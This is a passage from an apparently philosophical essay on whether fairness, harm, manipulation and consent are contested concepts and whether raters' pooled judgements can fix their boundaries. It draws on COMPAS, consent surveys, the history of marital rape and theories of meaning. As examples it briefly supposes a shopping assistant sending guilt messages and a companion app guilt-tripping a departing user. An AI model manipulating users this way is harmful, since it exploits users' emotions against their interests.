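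They would also have reasons. Chouldechova considers a simple policy that gives the maximum penalty to people with a high-risk label and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not have reoffended, the difference in average penalty between the groups equals the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the gap between the maximum and minimum penalties. If those penalties are three years and one year, non-reoffenders in Group 1 of the table serve about five and a half months longer on average than those in Group 2. A defender of predictive parity can answer that the alternative is a label that judges should trust less when the defendant belongs to Group 2. Chouldechova also notes that some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets extra help, in which case the extra labels in Group 1 might look like an advantage. New uses can change what seems fair, much as Gallie's condition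 of openness requires.

Evidence could still settle part of the COMPAS dispute. As Jacobs and Wallach point out, COMPAS counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending, so it misses crimes that lead to no arrest and counts false arrests. If the police arrest Black people more readily, some of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing. How much is a difficult factual question. If the true base rates were equal, the two criteria would no longer conflict.

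A more recent proposal tries to state what all the parties share. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, use a principle called fair equality of chances:

$$F^h(\cdot\mid s,d)=F^h(\cdot\mid s',d)$$

$F^h$ is the distribution of harms and benefits that a system $h$ produces, $d$ is whatever justifies treating people differently, such as need or merit, and $s$ and $s'$ are differences that shouldn't matter, such as race. The formula requires people with the same $d$ to have the same prospects whatever their $s$. If the harm is being labelled high-risk and $d$ is whether a person will reoffend, the formula becomes error rate balance. To get predictive parity, one could compare only people labelled high-risk and define the harm as having that label but not going on to reoffend. Both sides can therefore accept the formula, which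 works like a shared concept with gaps that each conception fills differently. Truong and colleagues say that it does not resolve disagreement about how to fill them.

Surveys of the public have not settled what fairness means. Truong and colleagues cite research in which people interpreted the same fairness metric differently depending on the explanation they had received. Answers to a poll about metrics may therefore partly reflect how the researchers described them. Fairness has the strongest claim of the four concepts to be essentially contested. People can resolve the factual questions around it and still have good arguments for different answers about whose errors matter and what justifies unequal treatment.

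### Harm

On the comparative account, an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it. On the bad-state account, it harms her if it puts her in a state that is bad in itself, such as pain or injury, whatever would have happened otherwise. The accounts usually agree. If a falling brick breaks your foot, you are in a bad state and would have been better off without the brick.

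The comparative and bad-state accounts of harm differ in cases of pre-emption, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Suppose Ann and Ben independently decide to break Carl's arm, and Ann does it first. If she had stayed at home, Ben would have broken the same arm in the same way a minute later. Carl is only a minute worse off than he would have been without Ann, so the comparative account implies that she hardly harmed him, even though Ben never touched him. The bad-state account gives the more natural answer, that Ann harmed Carl by breaking his arm.

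A defender of the comparative account could compare what happened with a world in which neither attacker came, and say that Ann and Ben harmed Carl together. That is an odd thing to say about two people who had never met, one of whom did nothing. But the bad-state account has trouble with other cases. A thief who steals half of a billionaire's fortune seems to harm her, though she is still very rich and in no bad state. And if a lifeguard breaks a drowning man's arm while pulling him out of the sea, then on the bad-state account she harmed him, perhaps with an excellent excuse, while on the comparative account she didn't harm him overall.

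Raters can face the same problem without noticing it. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous instructions that he would have found with his next search, a rater who compares the outcome with what would have happened anyway may call the reply harmless, while one who thinks about the bad results may call it harmful.

Much of this disagreement disappears once each side has its own word. Everyone can agree that Ann put Carl in a bad state and that she made him hardly any worse off than he would have been otherwise. They are then left to disagree mostly about which fact matters for a given purpose. A court working out compensation for lost earnings needs to know what the victim would have earned otherwise, while someone deciding whether to condemn Ann can ignore Ben.

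People also disagree about which states are bad enough to count as harm, and the boundary seems to have moved. In his 2016 paper *Concept Creep*, the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychologists had extended six concepts related to harm (abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice) to both new kinds of case and milder ones. Researchers on bullying, for example, at first studied children who repeatedly and deliberately attacked a weaker child. Later they applied the word to adults at work and to behaviour online, and some relaxed the requirements of repetition and intent. "Abuse", which had mainly meant physical and sexual abuse, came to include emotional abuse and neglect.

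Haslam's evidence, the history of professional definitions, shows how psychologists changed their use of particular words. It is only indirect evidence about the general word "harm" or about how the public uses it. It also does not show why psychologists began applying the words more widely. Researchers may have discovered that neglect damages children as badly as physical abuse does, and so learned more about what causes harm without changing their idea of it. Or they may have lowered the amount of damage required for something to count as harm. The difference matters to anyone using old labels, because raters who had learned more would be correcting earlier raters, while raters with a lower threshold would be answering a somewhat different question.

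Downward creep looks at first like ordinary vagueness about how much damage counts as harm. Outward creep is harder to explain as vagueness. The guidelines in *Beyond Static Benchmarks* that counted persistent changes of topic as harmful were protecting a group's ability to hold a discussion rather than protecting people from injury. Someone who rejects those guidelines may disagree about which interests a definition of harm should protect, and more facts about conversations might not change her mind.

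The dispute about harm is therefore partly resolvable. People disagree about Carl's arm largely because they use "harm" for two different relations, and they can fix this by saying which one they mean. The disagreement about which interests count is much more like the one about fairness, and seems to be part of the concept itself.

### Manipulation

Two examples from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show how much theories differ over whether manipulation is bypassing reason, trickery or pressure. In one, a teenager nags a parent for a new phone. In the other, a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation tells him that 90% of patients survive it, because the patient would be less likely to agree if he heard that 10% die.

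Pressure accounts easily explain why nagging is manipulative, since the parent can only stop it by giving in. The influential theory of Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defines manipulation as hidden influence, so it excludes a teenager's open nagging. It can more easily include the surgeon's case, because the patient probably won't realise that the choice of words is affecting him. Nobody is putting pressure on the patient, and what the surgeon says is true, but a trickery theorist could still include the case by arguing that the wording makes the patient pay too much attention to survival.

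Theories within the same family also disagree. Suppose a salesman sincerely but wrongly believes that tap water causes cancer, and frightens a customer into buying a filter. Claudia Mills holds that a manipulator offers reasons he knows are bad, so on her view the salesman isn't manipulating anyone. Jason Hanna judges the reasons by an objective standard, by which the customer's fear is misplaced whatever the salesman believes. Anne Barnhill suggests that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point. If she is right, surveying more ordinary speakers will not show which standard the word requires.

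Some philosophers say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure. This covers more examples than either theory alone, but leaves it unclear why one word applies to both. Robert Noggle's answer, in his 2025 "Mistake Account", is that manipulation always works by getting someone to make a mistake. Trickery leads the person to a false belief or an inappropriate emotion, and pressure leads them to act against their own better judgement. But giving in to pressure can be sensible. A parent with a deadline may decide, after reflection, to let a nagging child use a phone in return for an hour's quiet.

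Others doubt that manipulation can be defined. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that none of the features usually listed, such as deceptiveness or pressure, is either necessary or sufficient for manipulation. In a book published in 2025, Shlomo Cohen describes it as a cluster concept, whose cases resemble one another without all sharing any one feature. He thinks the metaphor of operating a person like a machine unites these cases. An influence fits the metaphor better the more it exploits psychological weaknesses, for example, or the less visible it is. On this view, cases lie on a continuum from clear manipulation to clear non-manipulation, with no sharp boundary between them.

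If Cohen is right, many disputes about manipulation are about borderline cases, where people differ over how much resemblance is enough. Others may arise because people give the features different weights. A rater who cares most about hidden influence and one who cares most about exploiting weaknesses could disagree even about a case that each finds clear.

The most stubborn disagreements may come from raters' moral views. Suppose a vegetarian tries to make a friend feel guilty for ordering bacon by accurately describing how farmers keep pigs. On the trickery view, whether she is manipulating him depends on whether guilt is an appropriate response, which depends on whether eating bacon is wrong. Two raters who accept the same definition and read the conversation equally carefully can still label it differently because they disagree about the ethics of eating meat. Similarly, according to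 the encyclopedia, it may not be manipulative to make someone feel guilty about a seriously immoral plan.

Philosophers also disagree about how bad manipulation is. Most treat it as wrong unless something justifies or excuses it. Cohen argues that it is not even typically bad, because he counts many small acts of tact as manipulation, such as using non-rational means to calm someone's insecurities at a party. A critic who calls only harmful or disrespectful influence manipulative may be talking about a narrower category within Cohen's. That looks like a confusion of concepts, which they could clear up by using a different word for each category.

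The philosophers in this debate have mostly tested their definitions against their own judgements about examples, and other people might judge differently. The experts and lay raters in Akbulut and colleagues' study disagreed on a few hard cases, though either unclear instructions or rival conceptions could produce such disagreement.

Barnhill has suggested that, for many practical purposes, whether an influence counts as manipulation matters less than which feature of it people object to and whether that feature is a problem. This works quite well for the examples above. Once people have said that the surgeon's wording was true but chosen for its unnoticed effect, or that the teenager was open but relentless, the word "manipulative" adds little except disapproval. So "manipulation" seems to combine several concepts, and separating them would resolve a good deal of the dispute. The dispute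 about the vegetarian would remain, because people disagree about whether the feature is present at all, and only a moral argument could settle that.

### Consent

When Bill Cosby stood trial for sexual assault, the jury asked the judge for the legal definition of consent. The judge didn't give one, and told the jurors that they would decide what consent meant to them. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers starts from this episode and asks what people like the jurors would say consent means.

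The standard view in philosophy and much of the law is that consent is valid only if a person gives it knowingly, competently and freely. On this view, her consent is void if she agrees because of a lie. Some theorists say this is because what happened was not what she agreed to, others because the liar broke a duty to inform her, and others because a deceived person doesn't choose autonomously. The law makes a large exception for sex, and only seven American states treat fraud as always invalidating sexual consent.

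Sommers gave American adults short stories and asked whether the person in them had consented. In one, Ellen makes clear that she won't sleep with married men. Frank, who is married, tells her that he isn't, and she agrees to sleep with him. Respondents answered the question "Did Ellen give consent to sleep with Frank?" on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). On the standard view the answer should be close to 0. The average was 77, and only 12% of respondents chose a number below the midpoint. In the other stories, too, someone agreed after being lied to about something that they had made a condition of agreeing or that clearly mattered to their decision.

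| Subject of the lie | Respondents | Average consent rating |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status, before sex | 100 | 77 |
| Insurance cover, before ankle surgery | 97 | 67 |
| What the police are searching for | 58 | 82 |
| The purpose of a research study | 51 | 73 |
| Termites in a house for sale | 48 | 73 |
| HIV status, before sex that transmits the virus | 52 | 49 |

Sommers repeated the first five stories with a nationally representative sample of 252 people, of whom 231 passed an attention check. Most saw consent in all five, with no significant differences between them. But respondents in the original study disapproved of the lies, rating the wrongness of Frank's behaviour at 85 out of 100.

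In the HIV story, many respondents were evidently sure of opposite answers rather than undecided. The average was 49, but the standard deviation was about 42, close to the 50 it would have been if half had answered 0 and the other half 100.

One possible explanation is that the respondents answered a simpler question. The legal theorist Peter Westen distinguishes factual consent, which means going along with a proposal, from legal consent, which can make an act permissible. A woman who submits at gunpoint gives factual consent but not legal consent. If the respondents meant only that Ellen had said yes, they would not be disagreeing with the philosophers.

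To test this, Sommers compared a lie with a threat. In both versions Ann agrees to sleep with Kevin, in one after he lies about being married and in the other after he threatens to spread an embarrassing secret if she refuses. A separate group had rated the lie and the threat as about equally wrong. Among 111 respondents, the average consent rating was 76 for the lie and 31 for the threat. A further study of 151 people added a version in which Kevin gets Ann so drunk that she can hardly stand. On a seven-point scale, they rated her consent at 5.5 when she was deceived, 3.9 when she was drunk and 3.2 when she was threatened. Since Ann agreed in every version, respondents can't simply have been reporting whether she said yes.

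Another experiment supports a weaker conclusion than Sommers's general claim that most lay people think consent is compatible with fraud. A surgeon about to operate on Sophia's ankle offers to correct a bunion on her other foot at the same time. She wants this only if her insurance will pay. In one version, he truthfully says it won't, she refuses, and he does it anyway while she is unconscious. In the other, he falsely says it will, and she agrees. The average consent rating was 8 for the refusal and 42 for the lie. Participants clearly distinguished the two cases, but 42 is still below the midpoint. When asked whether they would vote to find the surgeon liable for battery, 60% of those who read about the lie said yes, compared with 69% of those who read about the refusal, a difference that was not statistically significant.

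The ankle story involved almost the same lie about insurance and produced an average of 67. The bunion story may have made the violation more vivid by describing a surgeon who operated on an unconscious patient knowing that she would have to pay. The samples also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. But if a few added details can move the average across the midpoint, a single story doesn't reliably show where people draw the boundary of consent.

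Sommers considers several explanations for the general pattern and favours one she calls essentiality. On this account, most people think a lie about the essence of an activity invalidates consent but a lie about a side issue doesn't. The law similarly distinguishes fraud about what an act is from fraud about the reasons for agreeing to it. The explanation risks circularity, because people might call a fact essential just because they think lying about it ruins consent. In a follow-up, *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) looked for an independent measure in two linguistic tests of how people mentally represent actions. The test built around the word "by" predicted their judgements of consent, but the one built around the phrase "basically doing" did not. People's views of consent therefore seem connected to how they divide up actions, though not every measure shows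 the connection.

The respondents' comments also suggest that many of them care about both knowledge and freedom, as the theorists do, but treat freedom as more important. Many said that Ann still had a choice, because she could have refused or found out more about Kevin. One wrote that Kevin had manipulated her but still judged that she had consented. The theorists require both knowledge and freedom, so for them a serious failure of either voids consent, and medical ethicists widely hold that manipulation does too.

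Separating factual from valid consent clears up some arguments, but the experiment with the threat suggests that it won't clear up this one. Many legal scholars on opposite sides of the debate over sex by deception agree that a deceived person doesn't validly consent, so part of their dispute is about whether the law should punish the liar, not about the concept of consent. Public disagreement about which lies matter is closer to a dispute between rival conceptions. It might shrink if people had more time to think, or if someone described to them what a deceived patient has lost. Sommers's surveys recorded first reactions to short stories, so they can't show whether reflection or discussion would reduce the disagreement. For now, the dispute over consent looks partly resolvable, though some of it may be built into the concept.

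### Missing praise and missing exemplars

Gallie's seven conditions give a less favourable picture of some of these words than the test of separate words does.

| Condition | Fairness | Harm | Manipulation | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Appraisive | Yes | Only as disapproval | Usually, as disapproval | Weakly |
| II. Internally complex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| III. Variously describable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if its parts can have different weights |
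| IV. Open | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| V. Used aggressively and defensively | Yes | Sometimes | Among philosophers | Among scholars |
| VI. Shared exemplar | Perhaps | No | Only a bad example | Perhaps within medicine |
| VII. Fruitful competition | Plausibly | Unclear | Plausibly | Unclear |

Gallie's first condition requires an essentially contested concept to name a valued achievement, and harm and manipulation do not. It seems best to extend his reasoning about praise to blame, since blame guides conduct too. If people come to see pressure as the worst part of manipulation, they will tolerate subtle tricks and complain about nagging, and they will do the reverse if they see concealment as the worst part. One could instead say that people are really arguing about what it takes to leave others unharmed or to influence them honestly, but this is rather artificial, since a hermit who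 never speaks to anyone manipulates nobody and that is hardly an achievement.

Consent raises a different problem under the same condition. To call an act consensual is to say that someone had the authority to permit it and did so. That usually counts in the act's favour, but Sommers's respondents could rate an encounter as both highly consensual and very wrong. "Consent" is therefore a much weaker term of praise than "democracy" or "art".

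Exemplars are harder to find. Fairness may have one, since both sides in the COMPAS dispute could claim to be heirs to a long tradition of demanding equality before the law. Everybody accepts a broken arm as a clear case of harm, but nobody develops a conception of harm by imitating a broken arm, and both main accounts explain the case equally well. For manipulation, the agreed example is Shakespeare's Iago, who tricks Othello into false beliefs and unfounded jealousy, and theorists can compare other cases with his. But anyone who starts from Iago will tend to overlook pressure, because he manipulates by trickery, and theorists of manipulation are hardly competing to follow his example.

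Medical consent has something more like a founding text, a New York judgment of 1914 which held that every adult of sound mind has a right to determine what happens to their own body. Doctors and lawyers who disagree about how much a patient must know can all appeal to it. It would mean much less to people arguing about contracts, where the parties take on new obligations without any physical contact. There may be several traditions of consent, as Gallie conceded there were of art, and then a patient's consent and a house buyer's may not be the same thing. People who disagree about both cases at once would need to check that they are arguing about the same concept in each.

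## Whether a community's judgements can determine what a concept applies to

Someone can accept that people hold rival conceptions of manipulation and still think that counting their judgements settles where the concept applies. English speakers gave the word "manipulative" its meaning, and if they had used it differently, it would have applied to different things. So if a researcher asks 1,000 competent speakers about a message and most call it manipulative, it may seem odd to reply that most of them are misapplying the word.

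### The argument from use

The case for letting raters fix a boundary has three steps:

1. What a word applies to depends on how people use it.
2. When raters judge whether a word applies to an item, they are using it.
3. So the pooled judgements of enough raters fix what the word applies to.

The first step is hard to deny, since if English speakers had always called cats "dogs", the word "dog" would apply to cats. The second is mostly right, although the judgements of a rater who follows a researcher's written definition may reflect that definition more than her own use of the word. People also do much more with words than judge cases: they define them, use them in arguments, ask someone who knows more, and take back what they said when corrected.

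The third step doesn't follow from the other two. Let $U$ stand for everything people do with a word and $E$ for its extension. The first step implies only that

$$E=F(U)$$

for some function $F$. The conclusion needs a particular function, one that puts an item in $E$ whenever more than half of people's judgements put it there. The result of a chess game likewise depends entirely on the moves, but the player who captures more pieces may still lose.

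Suppose 100 speakers judge the shopping assistant's guilt messages, and 60 call them manipulative. If the majority's verdict determines what "manipulative" applies to, the messages are manipulative. If it takes near-unanimity, they are neither clearly manipulative nor clearly not. If all the speakers would defer to ten people among them, and eight of those ten say no, the messages may not be manipulative. Or what the word applies to may depend on whichever simple rule best fits the speakers' verdicts on every case they have considered. That rule could go against the majority on this case, just as a line of best fit misses some of the points.

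In *How Not to Change the Subject*, Haslanger (2019) separates the question of what a word means from the metasemantic question of what makes it mean that. The choice between versions of $F$ is metasemantic, and the argument from use needs a premise to settle it. Collecting more judgements won't supply that premise, because every version of $F$ can take the same judgements as input.

### When husbands could not rape their wives

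A good test for any such premise is a case in which most people later changed their minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Rape*, for much of recorded history people regarded rape as a property crime against a woman's husband or father. English common law held that a husband could not rape his wife. Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century judge, argued that she had consented by marrying him and could not withdraw her consent. O'Donovan's *Consent to Marital Rape* introduces the doctrine with the phrase that a wife "has no right or power to refuse her consent".

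Dorf on Law's *Using the Meaning of Words to Obscure Cruelty* (2019) points out that the rule did more than spare husbands from punishment. It provided that marital rape was impossible, so the question of whether the wife was willing on a given night did not arise. A law that only spared husbands from punishment could still have classified them as rapists.

Oregon removed marriage as a defence to rape in 1977, and the next year Greta Rideout accused her husband John of rape. According to *The Persistence of the Marital Rape Exemption*, he was the first man in the United States to face that charge while still living with his wife. A jury acquitted him. Exemptions survived in parts of the United States into the 1990s. England's Court of Appeal rejected the rule in 1991, saying that it was removing a fiction, not creating a new offence. Kenya still exempts spouses. Chemorei (2025), in *Beyond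 the vows*, traces this to the assumption that consent, once given, cannot be withdrawn.

Legal texts are imperfect evidence of what most people thought, since men wrote them without consulting wives. There was also dissent, and O'Donovan's article opens with an example from John Stuart Mill, who wrote in 1869 that a husband could enforce on his wife "the lowest degradation of a human being". (Mill did not call it rape in that passage, so he may have been objecting to the practice without claiming that the word applied.) But suppose that a pollster in 1800 had asked every adult whether a man who forced sex on his wife had raped her, and 90% had said no.

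If majority judgements fix the extension, the 90% were right. Early reformers who called it rape were saying something false, which became true once enough people agreed with them. Many reformers, like the English court, would describe it differently. They thought that the majority had been wrong about what these husbands were doing all along. The two descriptions assign different truth values to the sentence "A husband who forces sex on his wife rapes her":

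| | Said in 1800 | Said today |
|---|---|---|
| Reformers corrected a mistake | True | True |
| Reformers changed what the word applies to | False | True |

The second row implies only that people in 1800 used "rape" for a narrower set of acts. It implies nothing about how much the wives suffered or how wrong the husbands were, nor does it imply that reformers had started talking about something else. Haslanger argues that a concept can survive a change in what it covers. Scientists have redefined the metre at least six times since 1798, sometimes altering its length very slightly, and it seems natural to say that they kept the concept and improved it. She treats same-sex marriage as another possible example of such a change. She also describes a different kind of improvement, in which people come to better understand what a concept already covered, as when they learn that poverty takes different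 forms at different ages. Her framework is compatible with either row, and she offers no rule for telling which kind of improvement has occurred.

### Suitable judges

One way to complete the argument from use is to say that some concepts are response-dependent, a term that the philosopher Mark Johnston introduced in 1989. On the simplest version,

$$x \text{ is } C \iff \text{suitable judges, in suitable conditions, would judge that } x \text{ is } C$$

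"Red" is the usual example of a concept whose application a community's judgements can determine. A tomato is red if people with normal colour vision would see it as red in daylight. If all such people agreed that it looked red in daylight, it would be strange to suggest that it might really be green.

The formula is informative about "red" because we can find suitable judges without first knowing which things are red. We can show people pairs of coloured chips, ask whether the two chips differ, and select those who can make the distinctions that most people can. We can also check the daylight with a light meter. We can do both before we ask the judges whether a tomato is red.

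Crispin Wright argued in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992) that judgements can determine what a concept applies to, and not merely report it, only if (roughly) we can define a suitable judge without relying on what the concept applies to. Without that condition, we could define a suitable judge of prime numbers as somebody who calls a number prime exactly when it is prime. It would then be true that a number is prime exactly when suitable judges call it prime, but nobody would conclude that mathematicians' opinions make 17 prime. We could define suitable judges this way for any concept.

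Choosing judges of manipulation is harder. It seems sensible to exclude people who are being manipulated. A user who keeps talking to a companion app out of guilt may sincerely say that the app is just being affectionate. But if we exclude her because the app has manipulated her, we have already decided the question we wanted the judges to answer.

We could instead require judges to be adults who have read the whole conversation and have no stake in it. This requirement doesn't mention manipulation, so it passes Wright's test. But members of Groups A, B and C can all meet it, and they will still disagree about the guilt messages. To exclude some of them, we would have to add that a good judge cares about pressure as well as falsehood, or that she can tell when guilt is appropriate, and each addition favours one conception of manipulation over another.

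Labelling projects that screen raters with test questions face the same limit. A rater who denies that Iago manipulated Othello has probably misunderstood the task, but one who denies that the guilt messages are manipulative may just disagree with the researcher. Removing her would raise agreement among the remaining raters without showing that they are better judges.

If 60% of suitable judges call the messages manipulative and 40% do not, the formula doesn't settle whether they are, because suitable judges as a group would neither call them manipulative nor deny it. This hardly matters for colour, because people with normal vision agree about most things in good light. For manipulation, a defender of response-dependence could add that a bare majority is enough, but the argument from use lacked that same premise, and nothing in the idea of a suitable judge supports it. Or she could say that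 the messages are manipulative for some people and not for others, but then it would be hard to see what the two sides are arguing about.

Whether the formula counts marital rape as rape depends on who is a suitable judge. If any adult who knows what happened is suitable, most judges in 1800 would have said that it was not rape, and by the formula it was not. If a suitable judge must recognise that a wife's refusal matters, the formula gives the verdict reformers wanted, but only because we put that verdict into the description of the judge.

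Philosophers sometimes handle a related problem about colour by defining "red" in terms of how things look to people with the eyesight they actually have, so that tomatoes would stay red even if a virus changed everyone's eyesight. That works because there is little doubt about whose eyesight to use. To define "rape" in the same way, we would have to choose between the responses of people in 1800 and our own, and we can't use people's responses to make that choice.

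### Experts, samples and exemplars

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge gave accounts of meaning on which most speakers can be wrong about what a word applies to. In 1975 Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, which he called XYZ. In 1700, before anyone understood the chemistry, people on both planets used the word "water" in the same way, but Putnam thought that on Earth it applied only to H₂O, the substance in Earth's rivers. If a traveller had brought XYZ back to Earth, everyone there might have called it water and been wrong.

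If Putnam is right, use alone doesn't fix an extension, so even the first step of the argument needs correcting and the formula should be $E=F(U,W)$, where $W$ is the world around the speakers. Putnam also noticed that people rely on one another to fix what their words apply to. He could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still applied only to elms, because other people could tell them apart and he was willing to defer to them.

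In Burge's best-known example, from 1979, a patient believes that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints. The patient accepts that he was wrong, rather than replying that he was using the word in his own sense, and this willingness to accept correction is part of how he uses the word. In a 1986 paper, Burge argued that someone could sensibly doubt even what everybody believes about sofas, such as that they are for sitting on. People treat their explanations of ordinary words as open to evidence, so in principle the whole community could be mistaken.

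On these accounts, a 60% majority does not in itself help determine what a concept applies to. If 60% of people call whales fish, we learn nothing about whales. A 60% majority among marine biologists would be evidence about whales, but whales would be mammals whatever the biologists said.

This seems to help the reformers, since it allows a majority to be wrong about its own word. But water has a hidden structure that chemists can investigate, and it is less obvious what the equivalent would be for rape. One candidate is the absence of consent, which the agreed cases share with forced sex within marriage. However, any set of samples has many things in common. The rapes that everyone recognised in 1800 were all committed without consent, and all by men who were not married to their victims. Reformers argued that only the lack of consent mattered. They may well have been right, but examining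 the samples more closely would not have shown it.

Deference does not help them much either. The experts on rape in 1800 were lawyers, who would have cited Hale. It is unclear whether people defer to anyone about manipulation. The academics in the DeepMind study knew the researchers' list of tactics well, but a lay rater who disagreed with them might not feel corrected the way Burge's patient does.

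Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, combines Putnam's account with Gallie's exemplar. He argues that in both cases a word applies to something now if that thing bears the right relation to certain original samples. "Water" applies to whatever belongs to the same kind as the samples. A word such as "Christianity" applies to the heir of a tradition's early stage, which for Christianity includes the Bible, the life of Jesus and the first church institutions. The Christian Right and the Christian Left each claim to be the heir, and they can't settle the dispute by taking separate names because each wants to be the heir.

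Evnine illustrates this with an episode of *Star Trek* in which an accident duplicates an officer called Riker. Philosophers may be able to explain how both men continue the original's life, much as two roads can share a stretch before they divide. But someone still has to decide which man gets Riker's job and bank account. When two children claim their parents' cow, a court can name the rightful heir. Religious and artistic traditions have no such court, so Evnine concludes that there is no determinate answer about which claimant is the heir. He allows that argument can still matter, for example by showing that a feature one side relies on was a minor part of the original tradition.

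A claimant with 60% support would be like Gallie's "effective champions", with more followers but no better claim to the concept. If the larger party suppressed the smaller one, the dispute would end, but not because the larger party had the better claim.

The account covers fewer words than one might hope. Evnine thinks people are mostly wrong to call social justice, freedom and power essentially contested in Gallie's sense, because they tend to ignore the exemplar. The same objection applies to harm and manipulation. The account also has trouble with marital rape. If the exemplar for "rape" was a legal tradition that protected husbands' property, then judges who kept the marital exemption had a good claim to be continuing it. The reformers did better by rejecting the tradition's founding idea than they would have by keeping it. They could appeal instead to a tradition of bodily freedom,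 but then the two sides also disagree about which exemplar has authority.

### A sharp boundary that nobody can find

In his 1994 book *Vagueness*, Timothy Williamson accepts that use fixes what our words apply to but denies that this lets us find out where their boundaries are. His view is called epistemicism. Suppose an app repeatedly sends a departing user polite requests to stay, and that one request isn't manipulative but 50 are. According to Williamson, the requests become manipulative at an exact number, although nobody knows what it is.

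Williamson explains our ignorance of where the boundary lies by how sensitive it is to usage. If the boundary is at 12 requests and a rater believes that it is, her belief is right only by luck, so it isn't knowledge. Had English speakers used "manipulative" slightly differently, the boundary would have been at 13, and she would still have believed it was at 12. She can know that 50 requests are manipulative, because 50 is far enough from the boundary to leave a margin for error, but she can't know this about 12.

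If 60% of raters call 12 requests manipulative, an epistemicist can say that they are right or that they are wrong, because on her view the boundary need not fall where opinion divides equally. All the raters' judgements help to fix the boundary, along with everything else people do with the word. Williamson thinks that all this may determine the boundary in a way too chaotic for anyone to work out. He therefore accepts the first step of the argument from use but gives us a reason to reject the third.

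Many philosophers find it incredible that something as untidy as ordinary speech could pick out exactly 12 requests. Williamson answers that the alternatives are worse, because they require giving up the principle that every such statement is either true or false. Whoever is right, the view is mainly about disagreement over borderline cases, and nobody thought forced sex in marriage was one. In 1800 most people would have thought it clearly wasn't rape, and reformers later thought it clearly was.

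Epistemicism can still allow that the majority was wrong, if other parts of how it used the word "rape" outweighed its verdicts. William Blackstone's eighteenth-century legal commentaries defined rape as sex with a woman by force and against her will. Taken literally, this covers husbands. Hale's followers would have replied that a wife gave lasting consent when she married. How much weight the definition should get against the verdicts depends on $F$. Since Williamson thinks that nobody can state $F$, his view can't show that the reformers were right, even if they were.

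There is a similar gap between definitions and verdicts today. Hänel (2022), in *Problems of conceptual amelioration*, notes that the concept of rape has changed a good deal in law and common usage, but that myths about rape still distort how people apply it. Jurors who accept such myths, for example, are more likely to acquit. A dataset of those jurors' verdicts would record how they use the word, including uses that are mistaken under the definition they were given.

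### Arguing about how to use the word

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, doubt that people who disagree in these cases must mean the same thing. On their view, two cooks who argue about whether a dish is spicy can both be right by their own standards and still disagree about which standard to use. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which people use a word to influence how others use it.

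They apply the idea to torture. One speaker follows a United Nations definition, under which torture includes inflicting severe suffering to get information or to punish. Another follows a former practice of the US Justice Department, which required pain at the level of death, organ failure or permanent damage to a bodily function. The first says waterboarding is torture and the second says it isn't. Both statements may be true as each speaker means them. The speakers could switch to "torture-1" and "torture-2", but neither wants to give up the original word, because people think a government must not do whatever is called torture.

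If 60% of raters call the guilt messages manipulative, on this account they and the other raters may be answering different questions. The poll shows which usage is more common. Being common counts in a usage's favour, since shared usage makes communication easier, but it doesn't show that the usage is better. Plunkett and Sundell imagine a biologist and a chef who disagree in a biology class about whether a tomato is a fruit. The biologist's usage is better there because it groups things that belong together biologically, even if most people in the class use the word as the chef does.

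Followers of Putnam might object that facts about the world make both speakers' words apply to the same things, whatever the speakers have in mind. Plunkett and Sundell reply with the example of two employees of a catering company, one British and one American, who are writing a menu and argue about whether burgers come with "chips". Each knows what the other means, and it isn't plausible that outside facts make the word mean the same in both dialects, but they still have to decide how to use it on the menu. So even externalists need to accept that some disputes are negotiations over how to use a word, and the question is how many are like this one.

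One theory that Plunkett and Sundell discuss comes close to supplying the missing premise. Some philosophers hold that "morally right" means something like "approved of by my community". If "manipulative" worked this way, a good enough poll of the community would settle what it applied to. The standard objection is that members of different communities could then never disagree, since each would be talking about their own community. Plunkett and Sundell can reply that people who are each right about their own community's standards may still disagree about which standards to use.

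But this answer does little for someone who wants the poll to settle the dispute. On the community theory, a reformer in 1800 who said that a man had raped his wife was saying something false, while also proposing a better use of the word. The theory doesn't imply that the community's current approval decides whether her proposal was better. The majority would be right that her sentence was false, but could still be wrong about how people ought to use the word, which is what she was trying to change.

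Ball (2020), in *Revisionary Analysis without Meaning Change (Or, Could Women Be Analytically Oppressed?)*, argues that this picture makes people's actual arguments unintelligible. Someone who opposes same-sex marriage may say that the purpose of marriage is to produce children. Suppose she and a supporter of same-sex marriage mean different things by "marriage". If she uses the word in her own sense, the supporter can agree and keep using it in his. If she uses it in his sense, her claim is obviously false. Either way her remark is pointless, but it doesn't seem to be.

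The same goes for the husband who says that his wife consented at the altar and the reformer who answers that she is refusing now. They appear to be arguing about consent, and each apparently thinks their claim counts against the other's. Plunkett and Sundell could reply that ordinary speakers can't reliably tell whether they are discussing a thing or the word for it. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the arguments seem relevant.

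Ball suggests that an analysis people accept late in a debate can fix what a word meant from the beginning. "Rape" could then have applied to husbands in 1800 because of what people came to accept by 2000. On this view the reformers were right, and no poll can be final, because later usage also counts. But Ball also says that people accept theories on good or bad grounds, and that this helps determine their meanings. If a future society brought back the exemption for husbands and accepted an analysis to match, the reformers might turn out to have been wrong all along. Counting later usage prevents the majority of 1800 from settling what the word applies to, but it may not prevent a later majority from doing so.

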